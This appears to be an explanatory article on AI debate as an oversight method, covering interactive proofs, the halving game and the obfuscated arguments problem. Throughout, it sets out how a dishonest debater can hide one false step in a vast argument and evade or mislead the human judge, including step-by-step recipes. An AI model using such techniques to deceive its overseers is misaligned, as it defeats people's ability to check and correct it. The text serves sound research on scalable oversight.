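# Honest experts with limited computing power and the obfuscated arguments problem

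## Interactive proofs, debate and the assumption of unlimited computing power

An interactive proof is a procedure in which a weak party checks the claim of a far stronger party that it does not trust. Theoretical computer scientists have studied such procedures since the 1980s. Since 2018, AI safety researchers have studied them too, out of concern that people will have to judge answers, plans and programs from AI systems far more capable than they are. The best-known proposal is debate, in which two AI systems argue against each other and a human decides who is right. Strong theorems support debate, but many of them assume that the honest side has unlimited computing power, which real systems lack. Without that assumption, a dishonest debater can sometimes produce an obfuscated argument, which contains a flaw that neither debater can feasibly locate.

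For some problems, a judge who cannot find a solution can still check one. A person who has given up on a Sudoku, for example, can check a completed grid in a minute or two. Other claims have no solution that can be checked so directly. Whether Black can force a win from a particular Go position depends on an astronomical number of possible continuations, which no short document could list. The judge can still check many claims of this kind by asking questions that a liar cannot keep answering consistently.

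The strong party is called the prover, or a debater when two of them argue opposite sides. The weak party is the judge, whom papers in complexity theory usually call the verifier. A procedure must have two properties: completeness, which means that the judge accepts a true claim if the prover argues it honestly, and soundness, which means that the judge rejects a false claim however cleverly the prover argues. Either guarantee may allow for a small chance of error. *Beyond IP = PSPACE and QIP = PSPACE* (2026) gives the standard form, in which the judge always accepts a true claim and accepts a false one with probability at most 1/3. The judge can reduce the chance of accepting a false claim to below one in three billion by repeating the procedure twenty times with fresh randomness and believing the prover only if every run succeeds.

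### How complexity theorists sort problems

In this theory, a computation is usually called feasible if it takes polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length n. For an input of 100 symbols, n^3 is a million steps, which a laptop finishes almost instantly, while 2^n is about 10^30 steps, which no computer will finish. The judge is limited to polynomial time.

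A question is in NP if every "yes" has a short certificate, or witness, that the judge can check in polynomial time. For example, if the question is "Does this 300-digit number have a factor below a trillion?", the witness is the factor. MA, named after Merlin (the prover) and Arthur (the judge), extends NP by letting the judge toss coins and occasionally err. If the answer is yes, some witness convinces the judge more than two-thirds of the time; if it is no, every witness succeeds less than a third of the time. One such question is whether coefficients can be chosen to make two complicated algebraic formulas agree everywhere. Merlin names the coefficients, and Arthur puts in random numbers and compares the results. MA is also roughly the upper limit on what an expert with limited computing power can prove.

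PSPACE contains the questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. One example is whether the first player can force a win in a turn-limited game of Go, because a program can work through the lines of play one at a time and reuse the same memory. NEXP is the exponential version of NP, in which the witness may be exponentially long and checking it may take exponential time. One example is whether a map with 2^100 countries, whose borders are given by a short formula, can be coloured with three colours so that no two neighbours share one. The witness is a colouring of the whole map.

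Most researchers suspect that finding a solution is sometimes much harder than checking one, but nobody has proved it. Whether they are right is the P versus NP question, which was still open in late November 2026, according to The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026). 张 (2026) reports in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* that a few days earlier OpenAI and Anthropic had each published an AI-generated proof of an algebraic counterpart, VP ≠ VNP, along with a formal version for computers to check.

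### One prover and a judge who tosses coins

In 1992, Adi Shamir published a proof that IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of claims that a polynomial-time judge with random coins can check by questioning one prover with unlimited computing power. The proof depends on the sum-check protocol, which is easiest to understand when applied to counting.

Suppose the prover claims that exactly K settings of n yes-or-no variables make some logical formula true. There are 2^n settings, too many for the judge to try. So the two parties first turn the logic into arithmetic. "x and y" becomes xy, "not x" becomes 1 − x, and "x or y" becomes 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y). On zeros and ones the arithmetic agrees with the logic, but it also accepts other numbers, say the whole numbers modulo a large prime p. The protocol then runs as follows:

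1. The prover sends a polynomial g in the first variable alone. Supposedly it is the sum of the formula's values over all settings of the other variables.
2. The judge checks that g(0) + g(1) = K, picks a random number r, and makes the prover defend the value g(r) in the same way, with the first variable now fixed at r.
3. After n rounds no variable remains, and the judge evaluates the formula once, at the random point.

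If K is false, the correct g would fail the judge's addition check, so the prover has to send a false g. Two different polynomials of degree d agree on at most d points, so a random r almost always leaves the prover with another false value to defend. Over the whole protocol, the judge accepts a false K with probability at most nd/p. For PSPACE, the protocol must also handle alternating "for some" and "for all", and it needs an extra technique to keep the degrees low. *Two messages suffice for quantum interactive proof systems* (Liu, 2026) still starts from sum-check to prove that a judge with a quantum computer can check everything in PSPACE with only two messages.

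The judge's part is light. The honest prover's part, if it follows the definition of g directly, is a sum with exponentially many terms.

### Two provers who argue with each other

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a way to train AI systems on tasks where a person can neither demonstrate the right behaviour nor recognise it. Two AI agents play a zero-sum game in which they answer a question and then take turns making short statements, after which a human picks the winner. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on holiday, and Alice proposes Alaska while Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes two weeks. The human sees only one path through the tree of possible arguments, along which each agent has picked the reply it thinks strongest.

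To find out what such a game could achieve in principle, Irving and colleagues replaced the human with a polynomial-time algorithm H. If Alice makes one statement x about a question q, she wins when some x makes H(q, x) accept, which is the definition of NP. If Bob may answer with y, Alice wins when there is an x such that H(q, x, y) accepts for every y. Each further statement adds another "there is" or "for every". With a polynomial number of statements, the game covers all of PSPACE, because PSPACE questions are exactly those that one can write as such an alternating chain. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, find the same idea in 1981 work on alternating Turing machines. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that a later variant, cross-examination, reaches NEXP.

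*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that the judge needs to read only a number of bits proportional to log n to decide anything that debate can efficiently decide. If a circuit with a billion logic gates computes the answer, 33 bits are enough. The result assumes that the provers are "all-powerful", meaning that they have unlimited computing power.

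### The halving game

A debate about a long computation shows the burden on the honest side most clearly. Alice claims that a process started from a known state reaches a particular final state, and she also gives its state at the halfway point. If the final state is wrong, at least one half of her account must contain an error, and Bob picks the half he disputes. Alice then gives the state at the middle of that half, Bob picks again, and so on until a single step remains, which the judge carries out.

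A toy process starts with 1 and, at each of eight steps, multiplies by 3 and keeps the last two digits. The true history is 1, 3, 9, 27, 81, 43, 29, 87, 61, but Alice claims that the final number is 71. She is asked for the number at step 4 and says 81, which is correct, so Bob disputes the second half. She then says that the number at step 6 is 19. Bob knows that it is 29, so he disputes steps 4 to 6. For step 5 she says 43, which is also correct, so Bob disputes the step from 43 to 19. The judge works out that 3 × 43 = 129 and keeps 29, so Alice loses after three rounds.

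Suppose the computation has 2^100 steps. The debate needs about 100 rounds, and the judge still carries out only one step. But honest Alice has to start by stating the true configuration after 2^99 steps, or about 6 × 10^29. Without a shortcut, a machine that performs 10^18 steps a second would need about 20,000 years to compute it. If Alice cannot compute that configuration, she cannot defend her final state in this game, even if it is correct.

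Bob needs the same knowledge when he is the honest one. In the toy example, Alice's story contained exactly one false step, because 19 does lead to 57 and then to 71. She could build it by running the process backwards from 71. If Bob had disputed steps 6 to 8 instead, the judge would have found nothing wrong and Alice would have won. If Alice tells a lie of this form about a computation of 2^100 steps, and Bob can only guess which half contains the false step, his chance of guessing correctly 100 times in a row is 1 in 2^100.

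Counting works in a similar way. Irving and colleagues consider the number of primes with at most n binary digits. Alice gives the count for the whole range and for its lower half, Bob picks the half whose count he thinks is false, and they repeat this until the judge has only one number to test for primality. The best counting method they cite takes roughly 2^(n/2) steps, so for 200-digit binary numbers Alice again needs about 2^100 steps. They also warn that the halving game works only for deterministic processes. If each step involves chance, a dishonest Alice can choose the random events so that every step looks plausible while the overall outcome is extremely improbable.

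### The hope that lying is harder

None of this contradicts the PSPACE theorem, which concerns optimal play. Irving and colleagues say that they allow their models "arbitrary computational power" and that their complexity arguments are analogies, because they do not expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE. Brown-Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the original framework assumes the honest strategy can simulate an exponential number of steps.

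For real systems, the 2018 proposal depends on its central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." The theorem does not establish this claim, which the proposal describes as an empirical matter to be settled separately for each setting. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, treat this assumption as one of the method's weak points, together with the requirement that both debaters be equally able.

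Irving and colleagues did offer some evidence that honesty has an advantage. Two players saw an image of a handwritten digit. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns revealing pixels to an image classifier that received only those pixels. The classifier was right 59.4% of the time with six random pixels and 88.9% of the time with six pixels from a debate. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. The dishonest player had to commit to a false digit in advance, and without that rule the figure for six-pixel debates fell to 74.4%. But the game lasted at most six moves, and the program that chose them simulated 10,000 continuations before each one, so the honest player never faced anything like the midpoint of a computation that it could not carry out.

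They also saw that if Alice is much stronger than Bob, she may tell lies that he cannot refute. They propose using the same network for both, which makes the debaters equally strong. But both can still be too weak to find the error in an argument, and this is how the obfuscated arguments problem arises.

### Why the judge is a black box

So far the judge has been an algorithm that everyone can read. Human judgement has no source code to read, so one can only ask a person a question and record the answer. Brown-Cohen and his co-authors give the example of a language model that drafts a contract, where a misplaced comma can cost millions and whether a clause is acceptable depends on how people understand it.

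They therefore model human judgement as an oracle, a box that answers a yes-or-no question in a single step and whose inner workings nobody can inspect. The post *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* illustrates this with a review of studies on caffeine and learning. The instructions are to search the literature, discard studies with clear methodological flaws, keep the randomised trials that measured exam results after at least six weeks, and run a statistical model on those. The statistics are ordinary computation, but deciding whether a study has a clear flaw requires the human-judgement oracle. The debaters may consult the oracle too, in practice by predicting what a person would say, so only the judge's questions take up human time. According to Li and colleagues, all earlier theoretical work on debate models human judgement in this way.

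A theorem about proofs is of little use here unless it relativises, which in complexity theory means that it stays true when every party gets access to the same oracle. In *Relativization*, Hartmanis, Chang and colleagues trace the idea to 1975 work by Baker, Gill and Solovay.

IP = PSPACE does not relativise. Chang, Chor and colleagues proved in *The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False* (1992) that the two classes differ relative to almost all oracles. Sum-check breaks down in its last step, where the judge evaluates the formula at random numbers such as 5,021. If the formula contains calls to the oracle, the judge needs the oracle's answer at those numbers, but an oracle answers only questions made of zeros and ones. Likewise, a person used as the oracle can say whether a clause is fair, but has no answer when a yes-or-no input is replaced by 5,021.

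The PCP theorem also fails for oracle computations. It states that one can rewrite any solution checkable in polynomial time so that a judge learns something useful about its correctness from three randomly chosen bits. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan recount in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (2024) that in 1994 Lance Fortnow constructed an oracle for which no such rewriting is possible, even if the judge may read any polynomial number of bits.

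Better mathematics cannot solve this problem for a single prover in general. Suppose an oracle accepts 2^100 different questions, and an honest prover can convince the judge that it answers "no" to all of them when that is true. Now pick one question at random and change its answer to "yes". A dishonest prover can send exactly the messages that the honest one would have sent before the change. The judge will notice only if it asks the oracle the changed question, and with a million questions the chance of that is less than one in 10^24. Barbara and colleagues use the same kind of reasoning to prove a broader result, that for some computations that take t steps and consult a random oracle, a judge with one prover cannot manage with far fewer than t questions, even if the two exchange many messages and the cheating prover has limited computing power.

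Chen and colleagues built single-prover protocols for two exceptions: computations whose result stays the same when a small fraction of the oracle's answers are wrong, and computations whose oracle follows a low-degree polynomial. The first condition excludes the example above, where a single answer can change the result.

A second debater solves this problem. Bob names the altered question, and the judge refutes Alice's claim by putting that one question to the oracle. The theorem that debate reaches PSPACE relativises for the same reason. The debaters' moves are ordinary strings of zeros and ones, and the judge finishes by running H on them unchanged. If H has to query the oracle, it makes only queries that the oracle can answer.

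However, Bob has to know which question to name. He cannot work this out by reasoning about a black box, so unless someone tells him, he can only try the 2^100 questions one at a time.

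## How to build a false argument whose flaw neither side can find

In the example of the single altered answer, Bob lacks the one fact he needs because nobody has told him. A dishonest Alice can create this situation on purpose, even without knowing the missing fact herself, and building the argument takes her very little effort.

In 2020, after testing debate with human players, Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, set out the conditions under which this works. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, and in addition:

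- A small number of flawed steps make the whole argument invalid.
- The argument is so large that nobody is likely to hit on a flaw by going through it in a simple way, such as picking branches at random.
- Neither debater knows where the flaws are. The honest one can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

If any of these conditions fails, Bob can win. If half the steps are wrong, he soon finds a bad one by chance. If there are only twenty, the judge can read them all. If Bob knows where the flaw is, he can point to it. An obfuscated argument differs from a Gish gallop, in which a speaker makes more weak claims than an opponent has time to answer, because nearly all of its claims are true.

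Barnes and Christiano add that obfuscation is a threat only when the honest debater cannot convince the judge that the liar would have found any real mistake in the honest argument. Honest debaters sometimes have to give long arguments too, and a liar can always reply that there must be a mistake somewhere. If the judge is convinced that the liar would have found any real mistake, the liar's failure to name one settles the debate.

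### No factor here, none there

The usual illustration starts from the fact that a computer can quickly tell whether a large number is prime or composite (a product of smaller numbers) without finding its factors. By a theorem of Fermat, if p is an odd prime, then 2^(p−1) leaves remainder 1 on division by p. For 91, the number 2^90 leaves remainder 64, so 91 is not prime. This calculation takes about ten multiplications and doesn't involve finding the factors 7 and 13. The Miller–Rabin test is a stricter version that also catches the rare composite numbers that pass Fermat's test. It can check a 600-digit number in well under a second.

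Now take RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes, and suppose Alice claims that it is prime. Any composite number has a factor no larger than its square root, so she argues as follows:

1. RSA-2048 has no factor from 2 up to X.
2. It has no factor above X, up to its square root.

If both claims were true, the number would be prime. Exactly one is false, because only the smaller of the number's two prime factors lies below its square root. Alice puts X where, as far as either debater can tell, that factor is equally likely to lie on either side. The debate then runs like the halving game. Alice cuts each disputed interval in the same way until one number remains, and the judge divides RSA-2048 by it.

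This game is easy for Bob when the number is 91. Its square root is about 9.5, so Alice claims 91 has no factor from 2 to 5 and none from 6 to 9. Bob disputes the range from 6 to 9. Alice then claims that neither 6 to 7 nor 8 to 9 contains a factor, and Bob disputes 6 to 7 and then 7 itself. The judge finds that 91 = 7 × 13.

Bob chose correctly because he knew the factor. Each correct choice halves the range that can contain the factor, so after about a thousand correct choices only the factor remains. A fast method for picking the false half every time would therefore also factor RSA-2048 quickly. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which Alice cuts the range into q intervals at each step. With ten equal intervals, each correct choice would give Bob about one more decimal digit of the factor.

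If Bob guesses, he will almost certainly dispute a true claim at some point and lose, as in the halving game. Alice does not know the factor either; she only wrote down boundaries. Both debaters could run the Miller–Rabin test and see that her conclusion is false, but she has broken that easy question into hard ones.

How hard they are depends on how well people can factor large numbers. In *RSA-896*, Weis (2026) gives the two prime factors of the 270-digit challenge number RSA-896, found with Claude on 19 September 2026. Before that date, Alice could have claimed that RSA-896 has no factor below 6 × 10^134 and none from there to its square root, about 6.42 × 10^134. The smaller factor is about 6.37 × 10^134, so the second claim is false, but Bob could not have learned this from any published result.

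RSA-2048 is still too hard to factor. *Is RSA broken?* (2026) lists it as unbroken on 1 December 2026 and estimates that it is about 35 billion times harder than RSA-896. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that 2,048-bit keys remain secure despite this advance. EconoTimes' *Aaronson Rejects Rumors of Practical RSA-Breaking Factoring Method* (2026) reports that in late November the computer scientist Scott Aaronson rejected rumours that an AI lab had a practical polynomial-time factoring method. With such a method, Bob could pick the false interval every time, and Alice would have to base her argument on a different hard problem.

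### One false leaf among a thousand

Barnes and Christiano also give a construction in pure logic that shows how Alice can hide one error in an argument of any size. It uses "implies" in the logician's sense, where "A implies F" is false when A is true and F is false, and true otherwise.

Let F be the false claim that Alice has to defend. She picks a statement A that neither debater can settle and that is about 50% likely to be true, such as "the second-to-last binary digit of RSA-2048's smaller prime factor is 1". She then claims both A and "A implies F", which together imply F. If A is true, "A implies F" is false, because F is false. If A is false, only her claim of A is false. Either way, she has made exactly one false claim, and nobody knows which.

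Bob disputes one of the two, and Alice has to defend it by splitting it again. From here on she uses a slightly different split. To defend any claim X, she picks a fresh 50% statement Y and claims "Y implies X" and "(Y implies X) implies X". If X is true, both are true, since an implication with a true conclusion is always true. If X is false, exactly one of them is false, and it depends on Y which one. With B as the fresh statement for defending A, and C for defending "A implies F", the argument has four leaves:

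- 1.1: B implies A
- 1.2: (B implies A) implies A
- 2.1: C implies (A implies F)
- 2.2: (C implies (A implies F)) implies (A implies F)

There are four cases to check, all equally likely if the three statements are independent:

| Case | False leaf |
|---|---|
| A true, C true | 2.1 |
| A true, C false | 2.2 |
| A false, B true | 1.1 |
| A false, B false | 1.2 |

If A is true and C is false, leaves 1.1 and 1.2 are true because both end in A. "A implies F" is false. Leaf 2.1 is true because it starts from the false statement C. Leaf 2.2 then leads from a true statement to a false one, so it is the only false leaf.

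The second form of split keeps the number of errors at one, because it splits a true claim only into true claims. If Alice had kept the simple form and defended A by claiming B and "B implies A", B could be false even when A was true, so she would add false claims while defending true ones. After ten levels, about a third of the leaves would be false, and Bob would find one within a few random checks.

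At depth 10 the tree has 1,024 leaves, one of them false. A judge who checks 100 different leaves has about a 10% chance of finding it, and would have to check 512 for an even chance. At depth 20 the tree has more than a million leaves, and 100 checks find the false one about once in 10,000 attempts. Alice can add those ten levels with just ten more splits, because in a recursive debate she splits only the claims that Bob disputes.

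Li and colleagues prove that Bob and the judge cannot do better by choosing their checks cleverly, as long as each check is a question to a black box and every leaf asks a different question. This holds even if an honest Bob and the judge can see the whole tree, choose each question based on earlier answers and talk to Alice as much as they like. For a tree like this one, the theorem compares a case in which all 1,024 leaves are true with a case in which one is false. The false leaf can always be placed so that, after m checks, the judge's chance of accepting the conclusion differs between the two cases by at most m/1,024. The difficulty arises because the conclusion needs every leaf to be true, so a single error anywhere overturns it, while each particular leaf is almost certainly true.

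The logic version does not yet work as an attack because its leaves still mention A. A judge who could check "B implies A" could usually find out whether A is true, which would tell Bob which half of the tree to dispute. To make the attack work, Alice needs subclaims that get easier to check further down the tree, while it stays hard to tell which branch contains the error. Intervals have this property because they shrink until the judge can check one with a single division.

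### The same trick in ordinary language

For debates in plain language, Barnes and Christiano give a general recipe:

1. Alice starts with an answer that she has to defend, whether or not it is true.
2. She picks a related subclaim that is probably true if her answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if her answer is wrong.
3. She makes sure that an honest debater might have made the same claim. It also has to be substantial enough that, if it is false and she may nevertheless assume it, it helps her to support her answer.
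4. She argues that the subclaim is true and that it implies her answer. Bob disputes one of these, and she starts again from there.

The two probabilities in step 2 come from the logic construction. Alice's subclaim there can be "if my answer is wrong, then B is false", where B is a statement with a 50% chance of being true. This is equivalent to "B implies my answer". The subclaim is always true if her answer is right, but true only half the time if her answer is wrong, because B must then be false.

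Suppose a letter attributed to a dead novelist is a forgery, and Alice has to defend it as genuine. She claims that the handwriting matches the novelist's other letters and that so close a match rules out a forgery. The handwriting would almost certainly match if the letter were genuine, but in a forgery that depends on the forger's skill. The first claim is false if the forger was clumsy, and the second is false if the forger was good. Bob may know that the letter is forged but know nothing about the forger's skill, in which case he can't tell which claim is false.

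If he disputes the match, Alice again offers two claims in support. She might say that the strokes show the tremor of the novelist's last years, and that handwriting with this tremor must be the novelist's. If he disputes the other original claim instead of the match, he has to accept the match for the rest of the debate. This hurts him if the forger was clumsy, because Alice can now argue from a close match that does not exist. According to Barnes and Christiano, after many rounds either Alice is defending something true, or she has collected many false claims that she may take for granted and can easily use to support a false conclusion.

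This recipe is less certain to work in general than the factoring trick. Barnes and Christiano report that they could build such arguments for all the physics questions they were studying. But Barnes said in a podcast interview with Filan (2021) that they had not robustly shown this by experiment. They had written some of these arguments, looked them over and concluded that a person could get good at producing them.

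Such an argument may often be hard to build. A commenter on *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* notes that Alice has to spread the probability of error over many leaves, which is easy with prime factors but may be difficult elsewhere. According to the reply, Bob can win in most tasks of the form "find the best X" if he can spend more effort than Alice. Factoring is unusual because there is a very wide gap between knowing nothing and finding a factor. The forged letter is more like the ordinary case. If Bob spends another afternoon with the handwriting, he may go from 50% to 80% confident that it does not match, which gives him a good idea of which claim to dispute. Alice's recipe only works on questions where the extra afternoon would leave him at 50%.

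### What the judge sees

Bob can sometimes refute Alice's conclusion without finding the flaw in her argument. If the ink of the letter contains a pigment that nobody sold until after the novelist's death, he can say so, and the judge can send a sample to a laboratory. That short argument is enough, even if Alice's is impossible to search. An obfuscated argument is dangerous when the honest case is also long.

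Suppose that in one debate, Alice honestly presents an argument with 1,024 leaves, all of them true. Bob lies and says that there must be an error somewhere, but that the argument is too long for him to find it. In a second debate, Alice's argument has one false leaf, and Bob makes the same objection honestly. In both debates, the judge hears a complicated argument, an assurance that it is sound, and an objection that names no particular step. Checking a leaf rarely helps the judge tell the two arguments apart, because even in the dishonest one the leaf is almost always correct.

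The judge learns little from this difference. Suppose the judge starts out thinking the two cases are equally likely, checks 100 leaves and finds no error. An honest argument always gives this result, and the obfuscated one gives it about 90% of the time, so the judge should now be about 53% confident that the argument is honest. To reach 90%, the judge would have to check 911 of the 1,024 leaves without finding an error. Barnes and Christiano remark that anyone who can make that many checks does not need a complicated debate. Both sides could write out their whole arguments for a checker to go through.

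It does not help much to ask the debaters how sure they are of each leaf. Alice says that every leaf is 100% certain. The honest Bob, who knows that one leaf in 1,024 is wrong but not which, says 99.9%. A human judge cannot tell from a single claim about handwriting which of these numbers is right. (A later protocol does use Bob's probabilities against the factoring trick, but it rewards the debaters in a different way.)

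A general rule about whom to believe doesn't help the judge either. If the judge always sides with the debater who gives the long argument, Alice can prove false claims, so soundness fails. If the judge always sides with the debater who says the argument contains an error, a liar can defeat any long argument without reading it, so completeness fails for every true claim that needs a long argument.

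The factoring debate shows the same symmetry when both sides present a case. Bob runs a primality test on RSA-2048 and supports the test with a two-part proof: a certain lemma is true, and the lemma implies that a composite result is always correct. He says that one of Alice's two claims about intervals must be false, though he does not know which. Alice says the same about the two parts of his proof. In the interview with Filan, Barnes gives the liar's excuse as "I just don't know where it is because the proof is really long."

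### Telling the judge that the argument is suspicious

Bob could stop looking for the flaw and argue instead that Alice's kind of argument is suspicious, because she has replaced an easy question with questions that nobody can answer and an honest debater would have no reason to do that.

This reply works for factoring, and Barnes and Christiano do not believe their example would cause real trouble for debate. The proof behind the primality test is short enough for the judge to read in full. A mistake in it would also be far easier to find than a factor of RSA-2048, so if Alice cannot name a mistake, there probably isn't one. But Bob's failure to name a factor is almost no evidence that none exists, since for years nobody could name the two prime factors of RSA-896. Bob can explain all this to a judge who knows little mathematics.

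*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes a way to turn the reply into a rule of the game. Alice's argument depends on the hidden claim that she can tell whether an interval contains a factor. To test this claim, Bob multiplies two primes of his own choosing and shows the product to a fresh copy of Alice, which has not seen the debate. He then asks the copy whether there is a factor in an interval that he knows contains one. If the copy says no, he reveals the factor and wins, even though he has not found a factor of the original number.

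For this to work, Bob must be able to make problems whose answers he knows, and Alice must be unable to tell them from the real ones. If he picks his primes in a slightly unusual way, the copy may notice and truthfully say that it does not know the answer. A reader raised the simpler objection that the copy could answer "I don't know" every time. The reply was that this would count against Alice only if someone could show that Bob's problems and hers are similarly hard, and that no one on the project knew how to state that as a useful formal assumption.

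For some problems, Bob cannot make a solved example. A cryptographic hash function scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can control the output. Suppose Alice's subclaims are about whether some input produces one particular rare kind of output. To plant a solved example, Bob would have to find such an input, which is the hard problem itself. If the target output may vary from one problem to the next, his task is easy, because he can choose an input, hash it and announce the result as the target. The test therefore works for some families of hard problems but not others, and the post leaves open which ones.

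Outside mathematics, Bob first has to say what makes the argument suspicious, and the obvious signs also appear in honest arguments. One sign might be that nobody would have reached the belief by the route Alice's argument takes. But experts often reach a belief by shortcuts that a layperson has no reason to trust, and then have to justify it to the judge in a longer way. Another sign might be that the argument is long and every step has to hold, but Barnes and Christiano found that honest arguments can look like this too. They also point out that people have believed incorrect proofs for years, so even careful readers cannot rely on noticing that something is wrong.

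The reply fails completely when Bob's suspicion rests on intuition. Suppose there is no telltale pigment, and Bob knows the letter is a forgery because he has read everything the novelist wrote and this does not sound right. He may also sense that an honest defender of the letter would not spend so long on the tremor. If he cannot explain either feeling in terms the judge can check, he can offer the judge only his word. Alice can reply that she has read everything too and that the letter sounds authentic to her.

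Barnes gave a similar example from mechanics. An expert may know only from many earlier problems that a certain problem is easier to get right by tracking energy than by adding up forces. The opponent replies that adding up forces has worked better. A judge who knows some mechanics might side with the expert, but Barnes admitted having no idea what a reasonable argument looks like in quantum physics, and most judges would be in the same position.

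In principle, the debaters could argue about the track record. The expert would claim a success rate for the energy method in each half of the past examples, and the two sides would play the halving game down to a single example that the judge could look up. But a person or an AI system that has learned a habit from a million examples usually forgets the examples. The honest debater then doesn't know the success rate in any given half, and so can't tell which half contains the error if a liar misstates the record.

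## The human debates on physics problems that exposed the problem

Barnes could use physics examples because a team at OpenAI had run debates about physics for much of 2019 and 2020. People played the roles that the proposal by Irving and colleagues gave to AI systems. One debater argued for the right answer to a physics question and another for a wrong one, and a judge who knew much less physics picked the winner.

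In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues compare an advanced AI system to a hired physicist. If a layperson pays the physicist according to how good the answers look, the physicist has a reason to give lazy or wrong answers that look good. Rules that reward human experts for honesty might also work for training AI systems. If nobody can find such rules, it will probably be hard to train AI systems to be honest about things that people cannot check.

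### Three icebergs and a judge who cannot solve them

At first, the debaters took turns making free-text statements of up to 350 characters. Workers from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, judged the transcripts, but they rushed. The team then brought in clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on each debate and could question the debaters, but the debates still did not work reliably. So the team set a stricter target: judges should pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. The team ran debates, looked for dishonest tactics that worked, added a rule against each one and tried again.

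Most of the questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book by L. C. Epstein of puzzles that require understanding but little calculation. On a physics forum, neorich describes one about three baths filled to the brim, each with an iceberg floating in it. One iceberg contains an air bubble, another liquid water and the third a railway spike. When the icebergs melt, the water level falls in the bath with the spike, and the other two baths stay exactly full. A floating object pushes aside its own weight of water, so melted ice fills just the space that the floating ice took up below the surface. The spike pushes aside its own weight of water while the ice carries it, but only its own, smaller volume once it lies on the bottom.

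neorich could not accept the answer for the air bubble. Air has weight, so the trapped air should push the iceberg slightly deeper, and the level should fall when the air escapes. This overlooks the fact that the surrounding air also holds the iceberg up slightly. The bubble makes the iceberg bigger, which increases this lift, and if the trapped air is as dense as the air outside, the extra lift exactly cancels its weight.

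Such questions suited the experiments because attentive people often get them wrong, but someone who has studied them can be sure of the answer. A question about slinkies caused problems. Videos clearly showed what a slinky does, but neither the debaters nor the experimenters could easily find a convincing explanation, so the honest side had no argument to make.

Barnes and Christiano later tested would-be judges and accepted only those who answered all five critical reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong. This selected careful readers who were unlikely to work out the answers themselves. To stop debaters from arguing about what a problem meant, the team also let them put questions about its wording to someone who did not see the debate.

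### Evasion and misleading claims

In the free-text debates, dishonest debaters often won by not answering questions. In one debate about a melting iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the answer would change if the ice had frozen unevenly. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand, asking what "density varying" meant, and added a new question. In many debates, both sides ended up repeating their best points in slightly different words. In the interview with Filan, Barnes said that a judge with better reading comprehension might not solve this. If two physicists each say the other is mistaken, a layperson does not know which accusation to pursue.

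The team therefore introduced a fixed format. In each round, both debaters write an argument of two to four claims in at most 250 characters, then object to parts of the other's argument. Each debater concedes or challenges the objections. One challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round, and whoever wins the last round wins the debate. The debaters write simultaneously so that neither can impose a way of looking at the problem. Previously, a liar could break a question down in an unhelpful way and then lead the judge to the wrong answer using only true claims.

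Alice, the dishonest debater, could still mislead with true claims in the new format. For example, she might say that an iceberg with a bubble floats higher than a solid one of the same size, and that it loses its bubble when it melts. A judge may conclude from this that the water level changes. Bob, the honest debater, has to dispute one of the claims, but both are true. To solve this, the team added a question to every round: given everything in this round, which answer is better? Bob can dispute Alice's answer and explain why her claims do not support her conclusion.

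The team also switched from asking whether a claim was true to asking which of two answers was better. Some claims are hard to call true or false, such as "the king of France is bald" when France has no king. The change also helps a debater who is unsure, because "probably, but not certainly" can be a better answer than a confident one.

### Cross-examination

Ambiguous words gave Alice another way to avoid losing. Suppose she claims there are five primes up to 10: three no larger than 5, and two between 5 and 10. There are really four (2, 3, 5 and 7). If "between" includes 5, both of her subclaims are true, but she has counted 5 twice. If it excludes 5, her total follows from the subclaims, but the second subclaim is false because 7 is the only prime between 5 and 10. Alice can wait to see what Bob disputes and then choose the meaning that protects her.

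The problem first came up in a debate about an iceberg with an air bubble, floating in a bath. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement (the volume of water it pushes aside) increases, so water spills over the edge. This argument switches between two meanings of "the iceberg". The displacement of the ice alone does increase, but this doesn't make the bath overflow. The bath would overflow if the displacement of the ice and bubble together increased, but it doesn't. Barnes and colleagues found that honest debaters could not reliably explain this switch in the little space they had.

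Their solution was to save a copy of each debater whenever it makes a statement. The opponent can later ask this copy a question of up to 200 characters. The copy has not seen the rest of the debate, so it cannot tell which part of the argument is in dispute. Bob can ask the same question perhaps ten times, each time of a fresh copy, and show the judge whichever answer he likes. He asks whether "the iceberg" includes the air. If the copies consistently say it does, he disputes the claim that the displacement increases. If they say it does not, he disputes the step from that claim to the overflow. If they disagree, he shows the judge two contradictory answers.

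Barnes originally wanted debaters to write down in advance every claim they might need, but nobody can do that for a large argument. Chelsea Voss, who had worked on a similar mechanism in complexity theory, suggested instead questioning a version of the debater that did not know what happened later in the debate.

In theory, cross-examination makes debate much more powerful. Debate can settle only questions in PSPACE without this rule, but Barnes and colleagues showed that debaters with unlimited computing power can use it to settle any question in NEXP.

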